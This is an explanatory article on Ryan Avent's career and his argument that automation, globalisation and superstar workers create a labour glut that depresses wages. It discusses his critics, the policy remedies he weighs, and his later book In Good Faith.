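# Ryan Avent on automation, abundant labour and The Wealth of Humans

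## Who is Ryan Avent, and what question was he trying to answer?

Ryan Avent is an American economics writer who covered the global economy for *The Economist* for about 16 years. In his 2016 book *The Wealth of Humans*, he argued that more people were willing to work than employers would hire at good pay, and that this was an unfamiliar problem for the world. He wanted to explain why most workers' wages were barely rising even as computers, software and robots kept improving, and what would happen to those workers as the machines got better still. Economists had discussed this puzzle since the 1980s.

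### From blogging to The Economist

Avent grew up in North Carolina's Research Triangle, the region around Raleigh and Durham. He studied economics at North Carolina State University and economic history at the London School of Economics. His interest in cities deepened when he wrote his master's thesis on his home region, which has grown from fewer than half a million people when he was born to close to three million. Writing it left him wondering, as he recalled in The Overhead Wire's *(Unedited) Podcast Transcript 581*, why the most successful cities were not growing while their house prices shot up. He worked as an industry analyst at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and for an economics consulting firm, wrote about urban affairs for the Washington news site DCist, and kept a blog called The Bellows.

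The blog turned into *The Gated City* (2011), a short e-book in which he urged Americans to build more housing. He made the case again in *The third great wave* (2014), a special report for The Economist on technology and the world economy, where he compared two American counties. In Harris County, which includes most of greater Houston, the median household earned about $53,000 and the median owner-occupied home was worth $128,000. In Santa Clara County, the heart of Silicon Valley, the figures were over $90,000 and $657,000. A Californian who moves to Texas will probably take a pay cut and still have more left to spend, so people move away from the places where they would be most productive.

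By then Avent had been writing for *The Economist* for seven years, first as a freelancer and then on staff. He wrote its economics column, Free Exchange, for six years, and Talking Biz News later reported his appointment as trade and international economics editor. He then left for Select Equity Group, a New York investment firm, where he is director of portfolio communications. His latest book, *In Good Faith* (2026), is about how shared belief holds societies together.

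Little of Avent's work for The Economist carries his name, because its print articles generally have no bylines. The magazine says this is partly because its journalists debate editorials together and often co-operate on articles, and editors change some pieces heavily. Special reports are the main exception. Each almost always has a single author, whom the magazine names once, in the introductory lines of the opening article. In the 2014 report those lines end "argues Ryan Avent", so we know he wrote it. Free Exchange columns have no such line, so readers cannot tell from the page whether he wrote a given column or how much of it an editor rewrote.

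### The argument about robots

The debate that Avent joined took off in 2011, when Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Race Against the Machine*. They thought computing had reached the stage at which steady doubling produces startling results, and they illustrated this with an old story. A king agrees to pay the inventor of chess one grain of rice for the first square of the board, two for the second, four for the third and so on. The early amounts are trivial, but the thirty-third square takes 2³² grains (about 4.3 billion), one more than the first 32 squares combined. Brynjolfsson and McAfee put digital technology at about that point.

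Brynjolfsson and McAfee's best example was the driverless car. In a 2004 book, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had described turning left against oncoming traffic as a task whose rules nobody was likely to find. Six years later, Google announced that it had modified several Toyotas to drive themselves. Brynjolfsson and McAfee asked whether people could improve their skills fast enough to remain worth employing, and returned to the subject in *The Second Machine Age* (2014).

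The best-known number in the debate comes from two Oxford researchers, Frey and Osborne (2013), who estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of US employment was at high risk of "computerisation". With a group of machine-learning researchers, they first labelled 70 occupations about which they felt confident, marking each one 1 if the latest equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it could not. Then they took nine ratings of each occupation from O*NET, an online service that describes what American jobs involve. The ratings covered things that engineers found hard to reproduce, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. Frey and Osborne fitted a statistical model to the 70 examples to relate the ratings to the labels, and used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations in their data could be computerised. They called an occupation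 high-risk if its probability was above 0.7. Those occupations held 47% of American jobs in 2010, compared with 19% in the medium-risk band and 33% in the low-risk one.

"At risk" therefore meant that machines could potentially do the work, over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne did not try to predict which jobs employers would actually automate or what the future mix of jobs would be. Their model reproduced their own labels well, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, but that shows only that the labels were consistent with the ratings. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that nobody could judge whether the labels were right until the machines had arrived. The 47% is best read as expert opinion from 2013, carefully extended from 70 occupations to 702. The blurb on Penguin's *The Wealth of Humans* changes the timescale, putting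 the same 47% at risk "within the next two to three decades".

Avent cited the estimate in 2014 as one of several "radical thoughts" then in circulation, but his own argument doesn't depend on it. Wages come under pressure whenever the number of people looking for work grows faster than the number of decently paid jobs, and that can happen even if far fewer than half of all jobs disappear.

Westlake (2014), in *Our work here is done*, a collection of essays from the British innovation foundation Nesta, explained why many people doubted the whole story. Some trusted the economy to produce new jobs, as it had for the children of farm labourers. The economist Dean Baker blamed inequality on "the rich writing the rules". Others pointed out that such fears had proved wrong before, for the Luddites in the 1810s, Wassily Leontief in the 1970s and Jeremy Rifkin in the 1990s. A few economists, most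 notably Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, thought the new technology was less impressive than it looked. Avent argued against this last group in his own essay for the collection.

### "The Revolution Will Be Uncomfortable"

Pessimists about innovation use a thought experiment called the kitchen test to argue that progress has slowed. A kitchen of the 1960s looks much like one today, while a kitchen from fifty years before that had almost no electrical appliances and often no running water. Avent replied that the appliances had their biggest effect outside the kitchen. The share of married women working outside the home rose from a quarter in 1950 to 60% in 2000. According to one estimate he cites, household appliances account for nearly half of that rise.

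The appliances were a late product of electricity. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that changes most industries over decades. Steam is the other standard example, and Westlake thought information technology looked very much like a third. The benefits of such inventions come slowly because so much else has to change to make use of them. Electric power transformed manufacturing once factory owners redesigned their plants to give each machine its own power source.

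Avent's longest example is the factory. Before the Industrial Revolution, a worker paid by the piece could rise late, work at home and even get drunk on the job, and would merely earn less. Owners of expensive machinery needed people who turned up sober and on time and could read and count. That need led to pushes for public schooling and temperance, along with commuting and the fixed working week. The change took about a century, and Avent counts communism and fascism among its consequences. The car had a similar history on a smaller scale. A Model T could do 40 miles an hour and go 170 miles, but that was little use on streets full of pedestrians and in a country without hard roads or filling stations.

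Gordon wrote in 2012 that it makes little difference to people in a car whether they drive it or it drives itself. Avent agreed that the ride would be much the same, but he thought Gordon should have looked instead at how people would rearrange cities, shops and deliveries once a journey no longer needed a driver.

From this he drew the rule of thumb that a placid society is one whose technology is standing still. Unrest alone cannot prove that a great invention is at work, since wars and banking crises unsettle societies too, but the rule is useful for setting expectations about how long change will take. Someone who takes the factory and the car as models will expect a transition that lasts decades and involves a good deal of politics. Avent wrote very little about wages in the essay, but he turned to them a few months later.

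### Is there only so much work to go round?

The special report of October 2014 starts from a mismatch between impressive technology and weak growth in wages and productivity. Between 1991 and 2012 average wages, after inflation, rose by 1% a year in America and 1.5% in Britain. That was slower than economic growth, and most workers' pay was flat or falling. Labour productivity, the output from an hour of work, had also grown slowly, except for a spurt between 1996 and 2004. Economists call the combination of impressive technology and weak productivity growth the productivity paradox.

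Avent takes his illustration from a visit to Volvo's headquarters in Gothenburg. A taxi driver took him there, and an engineer then drove a test car onto a commuter route and let go of the wheel. The first motor cars put horse breeders and carriage makers out of business, but they made drivers more productive. A driver with a car could serve more customers, faster and over longer distances, and shared in the gains. A driverless taxi may make travel even cheaper, but no driver would share in the gains.

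Economists have a stock reply to worries of this kind, the lump-of-labour objection. They say the worrier assumes a fixed amount of work, so that any work machines do is lost to people. The amount of work can grow, because when a machine replaces workers in one trade, the owners, the remaining staff or the customers gain. They spend the gain on other things, and the firms that sell those things hire more workers. Farming is the classic case. In 1900 about 40% of Americans worked in agriculture, and households spent a little over 40% of their budgets on food. Machines brought both figures down steeply over the following century, and the displaced workers found jobs elsewhere.

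Avent accepts the mechanism but focuses on pay. When there is too much wheat, the price falls until buyers take it all, and the same is true of labour. Displaced workers can all find jobs again if they accept low enough wages. So the objection works against predictions of permanent mass unemployment, but it leaves open whether the new jobs will pay well. Avent argued that heavy spending on education helped workers move into better jobs in the 20th century. By 2014 he thought this was getting harder, because the share of Americans with degrees had been roughly flat since the 1990s while software was starting to do legal and accounting work.

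This argument falls short of proof, because new industries might bid for labour strongly enough to keep wages up, as they had before. Avent included the view of Michael Mandel of the Progressive Policy Institute, who held that jobs generally follow innovation. Avent looked for such jobs and found too few. Etsy, the online craft market, had about a million independent sellers, but only 18% of them treated it as a full-time job. In that chapter's closing section, which The Economist headed "Drops in the bucket", he concluded that such openings would offset some of the disruption but probably not all.

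Low pay could also help explain the productivity paradox. If workers are cheap, a firm has little reason to buy a machine that replaces them, and output per hour stagnates. Avent pointed to Britain, where real wages fell sharply between 2007 and 2013 while employment held up and productivity did badly. Westlake took up this explanation and offered a rival one that also fits the British figures, a long history of underinvestment, which many commentators blamed on short-termism and poor incentives for managers.

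### The Wealth of Humans

Two years later Avent turned the report's argument into a book. Allen Lane published it in Britain as *The Wealth of Humans: Work and Its Absence in the Twenty-first Century*, and St Martin's Press in North America with the subtitle *Work, Power, and Status in the Twenty-first Century*. The title plays on Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*, and the wealth it refers to is an awkward abundance of available workers.

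Avent argues that automation, globalisation and the rising output of a highly skilled few are creating more willing workers than the economy can employ at good pay. Most of these workers will compete for the remaining work rather than sit idle, which will hold down wages and weaken their bargaining position even as total output grows. Because most adults get their income and much of their social standing from a job, society will have to find another way to share what it produces, and people will fight over how. He had also become gloomier about the remedies. In 2014 he called education the best hope for reducing the glut of less-skilled labour. But according to *The Wealth of Humans* (2016), LSE's notice for a lecture he gave that September, better education, wage subsidies and a universal basic income "will no longer work as they once did".

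Avent expected a long transition, although the book's British subtitle and the headline of an article he wrote for the *Guardian*, "Welcome to a world without work", suggest that jobs are about to vanish. In the last chapter of the special report, he wrote that a generation on, people everywhere would almost certainly be richer, and that most of those looking for work would probably still find it. In a review quoted on *Ryan Avent*, a page by Avent's literary agent, Jonathan Conway, the economist Daniel Susskind found Avent's "slow but persistent decline in the importance of work" far more plausible than the popular picture of a robot in everyone's chair. Avent himself, introducing his new book to podcast listeners in 2026, described the old one as "sort of about robots taking the jobs". He said it had been "a little before its time" and that he rather wished it were coming out now.

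## How can better machines leave an economy with too many workers?

In a *Guardian* article that the economist Brad DeLong reposted in part as a *Must-Read* for Equitable Growth, Avent blamed the abundance of workers on automation, globalisation and the rising output of a skilled few. He explained how machines can add to the supply of labour in a March 2017 article on the productivity paradox. The economist Noah Smith quoted the main steps of that explanation in *Robuts takin' jerbs* (2017), a post on his blog Noahpinion. A person who loses a job to a machine looks for another while the machine does the old one, so employers have more labour to choose from than before.

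Globalisation added far more workers. In his 2014 report for The Economist, Avent used a McKinsey Global Institute count showing that employment outside farming rose by about 1.1 billion worldwide between 1980 and 2010, with about 900 million of those jobs in developing countries. Cheap computing and communications contributed by letting firms split production between distant countries, which brought workers in China and India into competition with workers in rich ones.

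Avent liked to use his own trade, journalism, as an example of how the skilled few benefit. He told Social Europe in a 2017 interview that the best journalists now capture value that would once have been spread among many more, while people who write routine financial reports are easy to cut. The same could happen in teaching, since a professor with a good online course can reach students who would otherwise have needed a department of lecturers.

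### How a glut turns into low pay

Most countries have programmes to support displaced workers, but Avent told Jeremy Kingsley in *Too many people, not enough jobs* (2016) that these aren't very generous and leave people more or less in poverty. So most displaced workers look for work again.

Few displaced workers can move up to more skilled jobs. A clerk who loses a job to accounting software may take one that needs less training, and the person who would have had that job then looks for one that needs even less. The computer scientist Armando Fox, in his summary of the book, describes displaced workers who "trickle down" the chain of skills and depress wages. Avent found that the share of jobs in the middle of the skill range shrank from the early 1990s and that employment among the least skilled soared in the 2000s, which fits this account. Growing demand for cleaners and drivers could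 have caused the same shift, but it would probably have raised their pay too, and Avent found that pay for typical workers was stagnant.

He therefore expected bad jobs to be a bigger problem than unemployment. He also expected fewer jobs to vanish than Frey and Osborne's 47% might suggest, because a job can change as machines take over some of its tasks. In the interview with Kingsley, he illustrated the outcome with the third greeter at a Walmart, earning the minimum wage. The greeter counts as employed, so a government that watches only the unemployment rate will miss the problem.

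More schooling helps the person who gets it, but Avent doubted that it would do much for everyone else. He cited Peter Cappelli of the University of Pennsylvania, who had found that most developed economies weren't producing enough suitable jobs for their graduates. The pay advantage of American graduates had held steady mainly because people with advanced degrees were earning more. People with only a bachelor's degree still earned more than people without a degree, but they could no longer count on their wages to keep rising.

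### The employment trilemma

Economists usually answer that new industries will hire the people old ones let go. Avent replies with the employment trilemma, the idea that a new kind of work is likely to have at most two of three features: high productivity and pay, resistance to automation, and room for many workers.

Henry Ford's factories show how work can be productive, well paid and able to employ many people, yet still be vulnerable to automation. Ford broke car-making into simple tasks, which made each worker far more productive. The tasks were tedious, so he paid well to stop people leaving, and the high output meant he could afford to. But once an engineer has reduced a job to a few simple steps, it is much easier to build a machine that does them.

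Installing solar panels is harder to automate, and it could employ many people because panels have become so cheap. But cheap panels also mean that labour makes up most of the bill, so customers notice a rise in wages more than they did when panels were expensive, which limits what installers can earn. Avent expected something similar in healthcare. As machines take over more of the technical work, the remaining jobs will increasingly be in basic care, which requires a good bedside manner and a willingness to do unpleasant tasks, but few scarce skills.

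Makers of handmade goods, by contrast, can charge high prices and needn't fear machines, because buyers like that a person made the goods slowly. These artisans are highly productive only in money terms, since each makes few objects in a day. But few people can afford their work, so the trade can't employ millions of displaced workers.

The trilemma generalises from examples, so a large, well-paid occupation that machines can't do could overturn it. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that as people grow richer they want relationships, status and exclusivity as well as commodities, and that this demand brings human workers back into production. If he is right, the market for artisans and personal services could grow much larger than Avent allowed. But it would still need customers with money, and in Avent's account most workers' incomes are stagnating.

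Other work also supports the trade-off between good pay and jobs for many workers. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that the effect of automation on an occupation depends on which tasks it removes. If automation removes the simple tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and the work pays more. If it removes the difficult tasks, many more people can do the remaining work and pay tends to fall.

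The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, objects to judging technology by its effect on one trade. Its *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) points out that if society needs fewer electricians to install the same amount of cable, the electricians no longer needed can do other work and total output rises. Avent would agree about total output, but he questions how well the other work pays, which an increase in output per person does not determine by itself.

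### Why clever machines might not raise productivity

According to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, American GDP in 2017 would have been at least $3 trillion higher if productivity had kept growing as fast as it did between 1995 and 2004. Avent told Kingsley that the shortfall arose partly because statisticians fail to measure some productivity gains and partly because firms need time to learn how to use an invention, as they did with electricity. But he thought the main reason was the labour glut.

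Cheap labour gives companies less reason to buy machines. Amazon owned a robotics company, Kiva, and could have automated much more of its warehouse work, but Avent saw little point in this while so many people were willing to work for $11 or $12 an hour.

Suppose a machine costs $50,000 a year and replaces two workers. If each worker costs $30,000 a year, the machine saves the firm $10,000 a year, so the manager buys it. If a glut of workers has pushed the wage down to $22,000, the two workers would cost $44,000, and the machine would cost the firm $6,000 a year more. The manager keeps the workers, and output per hour stays the same.

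The car industry fits this pattern. Avent noted that carmakers in Europe and Japan, where labour is expensive, used many more industrial robots than those in emerging economies. But low wages protect workers only temporarily. Once the machine in the illustration costs less than $44,000, the firm will buy it even at the lower wage. When an interviewer at Social Europe raised the case of Foxconn, an electronics manufacturer that was replacing some 20,000 already low-paid workers in China with robots, Avent agreed that people were bound to lose this kind of competition.

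Cheap labour also draws people into work that produces little, which can hide progress elsewhere. Take an economy of 100 workers, where fifty work in factories and produce $100,000 each, and fifty work in services and produce $40,000 each. The average is $70,000. Suppose output per factory worker then doubles to $200,000. If customers want no more factory goods than before, 25 workers can make them all, and the other 25 must find jobs in services. They take on less and less useful tasks, so average output per service worker falls to $30,000.

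| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Factories | 50 × $100,000 = $5m | 25 × $200,000 = $5m |
| Services | 50 × $40,000 = $2m | 75 × $30,000 = $2.25m |
| Average per worker | $70,000 | $72,500 |

Productivity has doubled in the factories but risen by less than 4% overall. If service workers had kept producing $40,000 each, the average would have reached $80,000. The economist Peter Orszag made a similar argument in *IndustryWeek*. People pushed out of farming by machines went into manufacturing, where productivity was also rising fast. If displaced workers now go into services that are hard to automate, rapid technical progress can coexist with little or no growth in overall productivity.

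In his 2017 article, Avent also argued that an abundance of labour destroys workers' bargaining power, and that low wages leave households with too little to spend, so the economy runs below capacity.

### Krugman's model and Smith's objection

Paul Krugman liked the argument enough to turn part of it into a small model called "Robot Geometry". As Smith explains it, the economy makes a single good, and firms can choose between technique A, which uses a lot of machines, and technique B, which uses a lot of people. If A improves while B stays the same, wages fall and more workers end up using B.

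The fall in wages follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that making one unit of the good with technique B takes K machines and L workers, and that the unit sells for 1. If r is the cost of using a machine and w is the wage, competition makes rK + wL equal to 1. Firms using the improved technique A can now pay more for machines, so they bid r up while machines are scarce. K and L haven't changed, so w must fall if both techniques remain in use.

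Smith accepted that this could explain weak wages alongside weak productivity growth. But it couldn't explain why productivity growth had slowed. If technique A starts to improve faster in Krugman's model, wages do worse, but productivity in the whole economy grows faster. The second illustration has the same limitation, because the average still goes up. It would fall only if service output dropped below about $26,700 a head.

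Smith could get slower growth in both wages and productivity only by assuming that technique B had stopped improving. The root cause would then be slower progress in the technologies that help people compete with robots. Smith also saw the process as self-limiting, because low wages discourage firms from buying robots, which gives workers a respite. Avent had written of "self-limiting productivity growth" in 2014, but he saw the cycle as a trap in which workers keep their jobs only as long as their wages stay low.

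### Was much automation happening?

Dean Baker drew the simpler conclusion from the productivity figures that robots were not replacing people on a large scale. Automation raises output per hour of work, so if they were, productivity should have been soaring. But American productivity grew by less than 1.1% a year from 2006 to 2016, he wrote in *Lack of Demand Is the Economy's Problem, Not Automation* (2016), compared with almost 3% in the decade from 1995 and in the long boom from 1947 to 1973. He added in *The Robots Taking the Jobs Industry* that a surge in productivity would probably bring faster wage growth, and he regarded the post-war boom as proof that workers can share in rapid gains.

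Avent denied that slow productivity growth was "evidence of disappointing technological progress". He argued that where people can't afford to stop working, rapid progress would itself create many jobs with low pay and low output. The reply is logically sound, but it means that national averages can't show which of the two men is right, since both expect the same numbers.

Figures for separate industries are more useful, and some of them conflict with Avent's account, in which productivity ought to rise quickly where firms adopt new technology and weaken where displaced workers end up. His special report cited John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, who found that the productivity slowdown was concentrated in industries that produce information technology or use it intensively. Avent suggested that services such as education and health might offer better prospects for future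 gains, but this didn't explain why the heaviest users of computers had slowed down.

### Technology, weak demand or policy?

Baker blamed a lack of demand. The economist J.W. Mason has developed this case in *Barron's*. He points out that the whole gap between American GDP and the forecasts made before the 2008 recession came from slower growth in output per worker. He thinks weak spending caused the slowdown, and cites Verdoorn's law, the idea that faster growth in output makes productivity grow faster. A firm with more orders than it can fill has good reason to find better ways of working.

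Avent also thought demand was weak, but he blamed the glut of workers. People on low incomes spend most of what they earn, and the very rich do not. In a passage quoted in The Earthbound Report's 2016 review of the book, he called this a "disconnect between what is earned in an economy and what is spent". In Baker and Mason's view, enough spending could restore growth in both wages and productivity. Avent would expect weak demand to return unless a larger share of income reached ordinary workers.

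The problem began before the 2008 recession. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writing for the World Economic Forum (2019), noted that private-sector wages in America grew by about 2.5% a year from 1947 to 1987, much more slowly after that, and not at all after 2000.

Other economists blame employers and governments. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, attributes poor wage growth to policies that shifted economic power away from low- and moderate-wage workers. In *Don't blame robots* (2019), a newspaper column published two years after he modelled Avent's argument, Krugman rejected the idea that robots were a big part of the problem. Douglas Campbell, replying directly to Avent and Krugman in *Robots and Inequality* (2017), asked whether only "Reagan-Thatcher countries" had robots. He observed that Japan and Germany had plenty but had not gone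 the same way.

Campbell's comparison is a good test because it holds technology roughly constant and varies the politics. It works better for inequality than for average pay. According to Avent's special report, real wages grew by 0.6% a year in Germany between 1992 and 2012 and hardly at all in Japan, both slower than in America or Britain. National policy may have determined who lost most, but something also held wages back in countries with quite different politics.

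By Fox's account of the book, Avent thought the essential problem was structural: employers could drive a hard bargain because so many people wanted the jobs. He didn't deny that policy had also tilted towards the wealthy. He cited Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman of the University of Chicago, who found that the labour share had fallen by about five percentage points worldwide since the early 1980s. They attributed at least half of the fall to the plummeting price of capital goods, especially computers.

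Smith quoted a good objection to this from David Autor and colleagues. If cheap equipment were the cause, the labour share should have fallen in nearly every firm, but in the average firm it had barely moved since 1982. Business had shifted towards "superstar" firms that pay out little of their income in wages. Smith suggested that the two findings might be compatible if the superstars were the firms using Krugman's technique A, but nobody had shown that they were.

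The best direct evidence for Avent is an estimate by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University, released in the same month as his article. They estimated that each extra robot per thousand workers put up to six workers out of work and lowered wages by as much as three-quarters of a percent, according to a *New York Times* report quoted on Slashdot. The damage was greatest in manufacturing, so the estimate shows that robots can hurt workers, but not that they explain stagnant pay across the economy. Acemoglu's own explanation, in 2019, was that investment had shifted towards automation and away from creating new, more productive tasks for people. This shift is close to the slowdown in technique B that Smith needed to make the model work.

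Avent's mechanism also depends on policy more than the word "structural" suggests. He wrote in 2017 that displaced workers take bad jobs because safety nets are thin. Governments decide how generous those safety nets are. If they were more generous, fewer people would have to take jobs like the third greeter's, the lowest wages would fall less, and the manager in the first illustration would have more reason to buy the machine.

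## What did he expect to happen to power and status, and how has his answer changed?

Workers can hold out for better pay when an employer would struggle without them. In a labour glut, the employer can easily replace them, while a worker who quits may not find a job as good. The employer can therefore keep more of what the business earns, or cut prices to win customers. Skilled people who face little competition for their jobs also gain, because they can buy other people's labour cheaply.

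In *Ok Computer* (2019), a post in his newsletter The Bellows, Avent argued that a machine can weaken workers' bargaining power before any firm buys it. He imagined that firms could already buy self-driving trucks able to handle almost any route, and that every regulatory problem had been solved. Most firms wouldn't replace their fleets at once, because the new trucks would be expensive and the old ones would still run. But drivers would immediately find it harder to ask for more money or better conditions. Those with the best alternatives would leave, which might lower the quality of the workforce and perhaps its productivity. Avent called such technologies a "reservoir of quasi-labor" that firms can draw on when it suits them.

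Many drivers in this example could keep their jobs for years while conditions got worse, so little of the damage would show up in employment figures. Finding it would require comparing drivers' pay with pay in similar jobs not at risk of automation. Avent offered no such comparison, and his example shows only that the effect is possible.

### Know-how that nobody owns

Avent argues that when labour is abundant, the scarce resource is social capital, the shared habits and know-how that make a firm, city or country productive and that no single member owns. A new reporter at a well-run newspaper, for instance, learns from colleagues which figures to check and whom to ring, and soon does better work than they would elsewhere. The reporter can't take much of this advantage to another job, because it depends on colleagues who have the same habits.

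Avent thought that social capital had become extremely valuable. He wrote in a *Guardian* article, which DeLong excerpted for Equitable Growth, that more than 80% of the value of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, was "dark matter". Their physical property and wage bill accounted for the rest, roughly the reverse of the pattern in the 1970s. He attributed a large part of the dark matter to culture, incentives and tacit knowledge. The 80% is weak evidence for how much culture is worth, because it is a remainder that also includes whatever investors will pay for a patent, a famous brand or a lack of competitors.

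DeLong introduced the excerpt with a related point about pay. He argued that for nearly everybody, marginal product is now far below average product. Marginal product is the output a firm would lose if one worker left, and average product is total output divided by the number of workers.

Suppose a firm of 100 people produces $20 million a year after paying for its materials, or $200,000 each. If one person leaves, the other 99 still know how the firm works and can train a replacement, so output falls by only $30,000. The firm has no reason to pay that person much more than $30,000 to stay. If it paid everyone on this basis, wages would total $3 million, leaving $17 million.

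In Avent's account, people who are hard to replace take most of the return because their threat to leave is credible. But DeLong thought most highly paid people could be replaced with only a small loss of useful output, so a good part of their pay is what economists call rent, income beyond what it takes to get the work done. If he is right, a high salary may owe as much to holding the right position as to having a rare skill, and training more people in the skill would do little to spread the money around.

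### Why insiders close the door

Cities also have social capital. Much of what a newcomer to Silicon Valley earns depends on the firms and people already there, who share knowledge and set an example. Homeowners gain when others want to move in, because their houses become more valuable, but they may lose some of that gain if builders put up enough homes for everyone. Avent addressed this problem in *The Gated City*.

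Countries control membership through citizenship and the right to settle. Avent argued in the *Guardian* that the better a country becomes at sharing its wealth among members, the greater the pressure to limit membership. If a country divides a fixed $100 billion a year among 10 million people, each gets $10,000. With a million more people, each gets about $9,100. Newcomers also work and pay taxes, so existing members could lose much less than this, or even gain. But voters can see the payment more easily than the newcomers' contribution, which is spread across the whole economy.

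This creates a problem for anyone who wants to answer the labour glut with redistribution, because generous benefits for members could make them less willing to admit others. A few weeks before Donald Trump won the American presidency in 2016, Avent told Kingsley that the political shift was focusing on "who we can exclude". But generous benefits can't fully explain this shift, because Avent thought existing programmes for displaced workers were not very generous. He also allowed for a cultural motive in his article, writing that many voters would want something more familiar than life among people with different customs, languages and religions.

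### What should people get instead of good jobs?

Avent didn't think money alone could replace work. A job structures people's days and strengthens their ties with others, because they feel they are contributing. He wrote that people don't want hunger to force them into unpleasant work, "but neither do they want to be written off". This is why he expected a fight over status as well as income, and why none of the usual remedies satisfied him.

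Education had helped workers get better jobs in the 20th century, but by 2016 Avent no longer expected more education to do much for anyone except the person who got it.

He was more positive about wage subsidies, in which the state tops up what an employer pays. He described to Kingsley a world in which people worked fewer than 40 hours a week at "crap jobs" and the government subsidised their wages. The shorter hours matter because, with a subsidy alone, employers could offer less and let the state make up the difference. If everyone also works less, employers have fewer hours of labour to choose from, so workers regain some bargaining power.

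A higher minimum wage raises pay without any public spending, but Avent pointed out that it may leave some people without work. In the earlier example of a $50,000 machine that replaces two workers, the workers keep their jobs at $22,000 each because together they cost only $44,000. If the government sets a minimum of $26,000, they cost $52,000 and the manager buys the machine. Productivity rises, which economists want, but two more people are looking for work.

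A basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no requirement to work, would let people turn down bad jobs. Avent called it "probably the logical end point", but he thought voters were a long way from accepting it. Most welfare states work as insurance, which people pay into when they have jobs and draw on when they are old or unlucky. A basic income would cut this link between benefits and work, and would move large sums in one direction, from people whose labour is needed to people whose labour isn't. Workers often prefer policies that keep pay tied to a job, because a wage lets them see themselves as contributors.

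Avent expected countries to reach a basic income indirectly, through more free public services and more wage subsidies. He thought they would probably attach some requirement to work or volunteer, so it would fall short of a true basic income. He was aware that his imagination might be too limited. He said that someone in the mid-19th century would have thought it mad to predict free schools, free healthcare and generous pensions within a century.

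Avent's ideal in 2016 was a liberal one, in which people would "work out for themselves what they're going to enjoy doing". He later no longer thought this was enough.

### Who would make the change happen?

*Books in brief*, a short review in the British magazine Prospect, praised the book but judged Avent "perhaps weakest" on the mechanics of political change. The reviewer was convinced by his case that the status quo was unsustainable, but added that such situations often last a long time.

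The criticism is fair. Avent based his hope almost entirely on the Industrial Revolution, after which more than a century of reform produced the broad prosperity of the 1950s and 1960s. He admitted to Kingsley that this was a single case and might have gone differently. If history could run again, he said, perhaps nine times out of ten it would end in nuclear war between communism and capitalism. The precedent shows that reform is possible, but not who would bring it about this time or why they would win.

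In *Ok Computer* (2019), Avent wrote that the Luddites, who destroyed machinery in the 1810s, were right that machines could harm them. Industrialisation ruined many semi-skilled workers, and generations of unskilled workers gained little from it. Conditions improved after workers had won political rights and, through a long and violent struggle, the right to organise. Avent now regretted the "reluctance" with which he had turned to organised labour in *The Wealth of Humans*, and described that reluctance as intellectual baggage he had since discarded.

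The firm in the earlier illustration loses $30,000 of output when one worker leaves, but it could lose most of its $20 million if all 100 walked out, because the know-how that survives one departure would go with them. By bargaining together through a union, workers can claim a share of the social capital that none of them could claim alone. But a glut of workers also makes it harder to organise. Where the work needs little know-how, as in a warehouse, an employer can replace strikers from the same queue of jobseekers that keeps wages low.

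*Ok Computer* also anticipates Avent's later interests. He argued that if machines kept improving at human tasks, the supply of labour would eventually become almost unlimited. The economy would then no longer need most people's work, so how they should spend their time would become a question about their community's values.

### From business culture to In Good Faith

His second full-length book, *In Good Faith*, came out in April 2026 and grew partly from a chapter of *The Wealth of Humans* about how businesses work. He described the connection in Brink Lindsey's *Modern faith with Ryan Avent* (2026), a podcast interview for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. While researching that chapter, Avent found that employees of successful firms willingly follow a code about what it means to belong there. He came to think the same was true of whole societies.

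He started the book before he left The Economist, as a study of blind spots in economics. He then became deeply depressed after the pandemic and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He decided that he had to believe tomorrow could be better, even without much evidence, if he was going to be any use to the people who loved him. This experience became part of the book's argument.

Avent defines faith as belief without the need for evidence, and he thinks culture depends on it. He gives the example of people who lived on maize and learned long ago to add lime or ash to it, which releases the vitamin niacin. No individual could have worked out why this helped, so the practice survived only because each generation trusted the one before. In his interview with The Overhead Wire, he distinguished this everyday trust from Faith with a capital F, a shared story about why people should behave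 in a certain way. It can be as small as doctors' professional ethics or as large as a religion.

His largest historical claim is that Christianity helped make modern growth possible. Over many centuries it replaced kinship-based morality with rules that applied to everybody, which made it easier for unrelated people to form universities, guilds and companies. He doesn't think Christianity was the only route to prosperity or that a country must remain Christian to stay rich.

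He argues that people then came to believe in what he calls the Modern Faith, the idea that well-designed systems and incentives keep a society working whatever its members value. A review for The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical Christian organisation, quotes him defining it as "a supreme confidence in correct systems". Early economists such as Adam Smith assumed that people had moral obligations. Their successors built powerful theories in which markets turn self-interest into good results, and over time many people took this as permission to look after themselves.

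Lindsey gave an example from business. Milton Friedman held that a company's only responsibility was to make profits within the rules. But companies can lobby to change the rules, and if the penalty for breaking one is a fine, they can treat the fine as a cost of doing business. Friedman's advice is sensible as long as managers have other moral commitments, but becomes dangerous as those commitments weaken.

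### Is the Modern Faith only for elites?

Lindsey doubted that many people actually hold the Modern Faith. He said policy experts think of society as a system of incentives, but most people don't. In private life, most people ask whether they are good spouses, friends or neighbours. He suspected the trouble was that people now depend so little on these relationships. Families once worked together on farms, and neighbours helped each other through bad times. Now people buy many of these services or get them from the government, so they have less practice in the part of life where moral thinking comes naturally.

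Avent called this "a good pushback". He conceded that his account glosses over many of the mechanisms and probably makes the Modern Faith look too much like the only cause. But he argued that elites hold critical positions, such as running newspapers and media companies, and that other people learn from them what counts as acceptable. Nobody needs to have read Friedman for this to work, because people notice how others behave and adjust their own standards.

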